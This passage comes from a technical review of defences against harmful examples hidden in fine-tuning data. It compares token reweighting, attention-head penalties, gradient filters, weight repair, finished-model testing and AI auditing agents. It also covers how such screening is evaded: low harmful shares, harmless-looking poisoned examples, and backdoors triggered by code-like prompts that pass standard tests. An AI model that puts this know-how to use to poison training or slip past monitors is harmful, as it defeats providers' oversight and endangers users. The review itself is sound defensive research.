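The method in An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, called DR-SFT, works on single tokens. It uses two fixed reference models, one safe and one whose safety training the team has deliberately removed. If the unsafe model finds a token far more probable than the safe one does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer. At the settings the team used, the weight on each token comes to about

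min(1, 2 × P_safe ÷ (P_safe + P_unsafe)).

A token that has the same probability under both models gets full weight. A token with a probability of 1% under the safe model and 50% under the unsafe model gets about 4% of full weight.

Entesari and Fazlyab instead monitor 5,000 safe answers during training and allow the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of them. Before each step, the algorithm estimates whether the planned change in the weights meets a slightly stricter version of this limit. If it doesn't, the algorithm corrects the change as little as possible so that it does. This limits how many refusals can collapse, whereas a limit on the average loss would allow a few to collapse as long as the others held up.

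*Surgery* acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct most of their attention to a single token, usually the first. The method penalises a head when it does this more for harmful answers than for refusals. The evidence that these heads cause harm is inconsistent, because the paper's heading and its description of the main experiment give opposite effects for switching them off, but the defence may work even if the explanation is wrong.

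*GradShield* describes a filter that a provider applies only if the finished model fails a safety test. The filter scores each training example by the dot product of two gradients, much like g in the earlier sections, so a high score means the example pushes the model towards compliance. The provider deletes the highest-scoring examples, retrains from the original model and repeats the test. If the model still fails after a set number of rounds, the provider rejects the job.

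### How the defences hold up as the share changes

The table compares these methods with ordinary training on the same data. Harm is the attack success rate for *GradShield* and DR-SFT and the percentage of answers flagged as harmful for the other methods, so the rows are not comparable.

| Defence and task | Harm with the defence, by harmful share | Harm without it | Task score with it | Task score without it |
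|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody*, maths | 0%: 1.0; 5%: 1.1; 10%: 1.0; 15%: 1.1; 20%: 1.2; 25%: 1.3 | 2.1 to 27.9 | 14.4–15.8% | 10.5–12.2% |
| *Surgery*, maths | 0%: 5.5; 5%: 8.8; 10%: 8.9; 15%: 9.6; 20%: 9.3 | 15.1 to 28.0 | 68.3–69.4% | 64.7–67.2% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab, film reviews, Qwen-3.5-4B | 5%: 31.1; 10%: 32.5; 25%: 33.9; 50%: 34.0 | 42.5 to 54.6 | 95.7–96.2% | 97.3–98.5% |
| *GradShield*, dialogue summaries | 10%: 1; 30%: 2; 50%: 1; 70%: 0; 90%: 25 | 95 to 99 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.51–0.54 |
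| An and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0%: 2.1; 100%: 2.1 | 22.1 and 87.8 | 50.4 (at 0%) | 51.6 (at 0%) |

Most of these defences keep harm nearly level as the share of harmful examples rises. Qwen's scores are high because the model already scored 35.0% before the harmful fine-tuning, and the defence prevented any increase. *GradShield* needed one round of filtering at shares of 10% and 30%, and two rounds at higher shares. At 90%, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded after the second round.

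None of the four sweeps includes a harmful share between zero and 5%. The smallest contaminated dataset in the *Antibody*, *Surgery* and Qwen rows has 50 harmful examples in 1,000, and a reviewer who reads 58 of the 1,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The published tests therefore cover the contaminated datasets that screening is most likely to catch.

In a file of the same size, a lower share should be easier to defend against, so the gap matters less for small files. But a large file can contain many harmful examples even at a low share, since 1% of 50,000 is 500. *Surgery* ran the closest test to this case, keeping the share at 10% while increasing the dataset from 500 examples to 2,500. The number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 250, and the defended model's score stayed between 8.3% and 9.7%. The undefended model's score showed no trend either, perhaps because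 it had already levelled off. In *Antibody*, by contrast, larger datasets at a fixed share of 20% made the undefended model more harmful.

*GradShield* could have a different problem when the share of harmful examples is low. It sets its cut-off by checking whether the scores form one group or two, and with ten harmful examples in 10,000, the second group may be too small to detect. The filter also runs only if the model fails the first safety test, which a slightly damaged model might pass.

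The effect on the customer's task depends on the defence and the task. Models trained with *Antibody* or *Surgery* scored slightly higher on maths than those trained without a defence. Entesari and Fazlyab's method lowered scores on film reviews by one to two points, but on maths, when 50% of the training examples were harmful, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy was 26.7% with the method and 63.3% without it. DR-SFT lowered scores on dialogue summaries by one to three points across three models.

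The methods also differ in how much computing they need. *Surgery* lengthened a training run from 0.19 to 0.24 hours, while the method that Entesari and Fazlyab propose roughly doubles the time per step. *GradShield* adds almost no computing when the model passes its first test. Otherwise, scoring the examples takes about as long as one epoch, and the provider has to repeat the training.

Each result in the table comes from the team that designed the defence, and older defences have often done worse when other teams tested them. One is Booster, a form of safety training meant to resist later harmful fine-tuning. At a harmful share of 5%, it reduced the score from 10.7% to 1.8% in the *Antibody* experiments. In those by Entesari and Fazlyab, it raised the score from 42.5% with no defence to 46.4%. Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, reduced harm by only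 8 points in two of the papers and 3 points in a third.

Changes in the set-up can also weaken the newer defences. When the benign data was open-ended chat instead of maths, the harmfulness score was 24.2% with *Antibody* and 39.5% without it. In *Surgery*, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised the score from 8.9% to 23.3%, although ordinary training at that rate also ruined the model's maths.

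### Filtering by effect or by content

*GradShield* also directly tests deleting flagged examples, the method that did best in the screening calculations. It mixes 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, removes whatever each filter flags, and trains Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The table shows the attack success rate for three kinds of harmful example. The original model's rate was 0–4%.

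| Filter | Openly harmful answers | Milder red-teaming data | Examples that look harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| *GradShield* | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Deleting harmful examples works well when the classifier recognises them. Llama Guard removed nearly all the danger from the openly harmful data, while OpenAI's tool left most of it. Neither was reliable on harmful examples that look harmless. A gradient-based filter can catch these because it scores each example by its effect on the model. This is an advantage over screening by content, but the comparison used data with a harmful share of about 9%.

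### Repairing the weights

A provider can also try to remove the damage after training. Lee and colleagues split the change in each weight matrix into components and subtracted the largest ones. They tested this on nine Llama models, each trained on 100 examples of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful. Removing four components restored refusal rates to 98–100% in every case, without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

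The repair can remove much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Even when the repair removed the fewest components needed, the models kept 98% of the improvement in loss on reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own answers matched them. The repair's effectiveness also depends on the training settings. In tests on 100 harmful examples, removing two components restored nearly all refusals after a short run that trained only part of each layer, but about a third after a longer run that trained more of each layer. Attackers who knew about the repair could defeat it.

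The team looked for a sign in the weights that the repair had failed. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, their detector caught three of 14 failures and missed ten that came from ordinary fine-tuning, so a provider that repairs a model this way still has to test it.

### Testing the finished model

Microsoft and OpenAI both check finished models automatically, and OpenAI's check has been tested at lower harmful shares than any other safeguard. It blocked every version of GPT-4o that Bowen and colleagues had trained on data containing 0.5 to 2% harmful examples. OpenAI had no such check for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so customers could have used the damaged versions of those models. The evidence is thin, because there were only five versions of GPT-4o, and the check raised a false alarm on GPT-4o mini. Still, it blocked models trained on files that a reviewer reading a small sample could easily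 have passed.

Testing the model has a clear advantage over screening the data because it can reveal lost refusals whether they come from a harmful example that the classifier missed or from benign data that weakened the model.

Detecting a small amount of damage takes many test prompts. Suppose a model normally gives harmful answers to 2% of test requests and fine-tuning raises this to 5%. With 100 requests, a provider that blocks models with five or more harmful answers would wrongly block about 5% of undamaged models and catch 56% of damaged ones. With 330 requests and a threshold of 12 or more, it would wrongly block about 4% and catch about 90%. Running more prompts takes little compute compared with training, but it helps only if the prompts are of the kind that lead the model to give harmful answers.

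### Agents that audit a training job

A fixed list of requests cannot take account of what is in the customer's file. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as an auditing agent. The agent could read training examples, ask for a summary of the whole file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a set of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to the training data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

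The team tested the agent on eight deliberately harmful fine-tuning jobs and five benign ones, auditing each 20 times. Ordinary content moderation had missed the harm in all eight. The table shows the agent's detection rate with different tools, at a cut-off that allowed false alarms in at most 1% of benign audits.

| What the agent could do | Harmful jobs detected |
|---|---|
| Question the two models | 1.4% |
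| Run the standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read training examples | 23.1% |
| Question the models, read examples and run adapted requests | 47.7% |
| Use all the tools | 56.2% |

The best agent caught every harmful job in at least one of its 20 audits, but its average detection rate was 56%, so many jobs would go undetected. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 audits of benign jobs, covering five models, so 1% is a single audit. When the team allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with all the tools fell to 6.2%.

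Even a false-positive rate of 1% would produce many false alarms if harmful jobs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, the agent would flag about 56 of them and 99 benign ones, so only about a third of its flags would be right. Some false alarms did reflect a real loss of safety. The agent sometimes gave a high score to a model trained on Alpaca, where benign data had weakened the refusals.

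Combining audits improved detection. Another agent that reviewed ten separate audits and could investigate further detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, using only training examples and questions to the models. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

In one of the eight datasets, 1% of the examples were harmful, which makes this one of the few tests at a share that sampling might miss. The agent usually missed the problem when it could read only individual examples. An audit lasted around 20 steps and each step could show one example, so an agent that spent every step reading would have had about an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. The agent caught this dataset once it could ask for a summary of the whole file. Other copies of a language model read every example in chunks to write the summary, so this tool is closer to per-example moderation than to sampling.

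### Looking for harm in the weights

Auditing the weights, for example with the coordinate s_H from Bao and colleagues, could in principle reveal damage that no test prompt brings out. This is less promising when a large file contains few harmful examples, because s_H mainly follows their share. Twenty in 10,000 would probably barely move it, even if they did real damage.

### Which checks cover the gaps in screening

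Deleting flagged examples and freezing the lower layers could complement each other. In the earlier calculation, a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a sensible job-level threshold left an average of fewer than four harmful examples in a file of 10,000. Freezing the lower layers preserved Llama's refusals with as many as ten harmful examples. Nobody has tested the two together on a file of that size, where thousands of benign examples would also change the upper layers.

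If the classifier consistently misses some kinds of harmful examples, far more may remain than freezing can handle. Testing the finished model is then the main safeguard. If the model fails the test, the provider can reject the job or use a gradient-based filter to find the examples that the classifier missed. These steps also address damage from benign data, at least when the test contains enough requests.

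A standard test does not cover harm that appears only with a particular cue. The GPT-4o models trained on diluted insecure code would probably have passed one, because they misbehaved almost only when a prompt resembled code. *GradShield* would then have released them without filtering anything, and its design explicitly excludes backdoors. The defences that act during training might not help either. *Antibody* gives a low weight to answers when the model is more likely to refuse, but a model would not normally refuse an ordinary coding request, so insecure code would keep a high weight. DR-SFT relies on an unsafe reference model, and may miss kinds of harm that model was not trained on, as An and colleagues warn.

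The most practical remedy is to repeat the safety test with prompts modelled on the customer's own data, using its system prompts, formats and subjects. Results from Egler and colleagues support this, since agents did much better when they could read the training examples and adapt their requests to them. But a tester who models prompts on a random sample of the file will probably miss a cue that only a few examples contain. Using examples from every source and format in the file would make the tester more likely to find the cue, unless it is less visible, such as the subject of fish in a collection of recipes.
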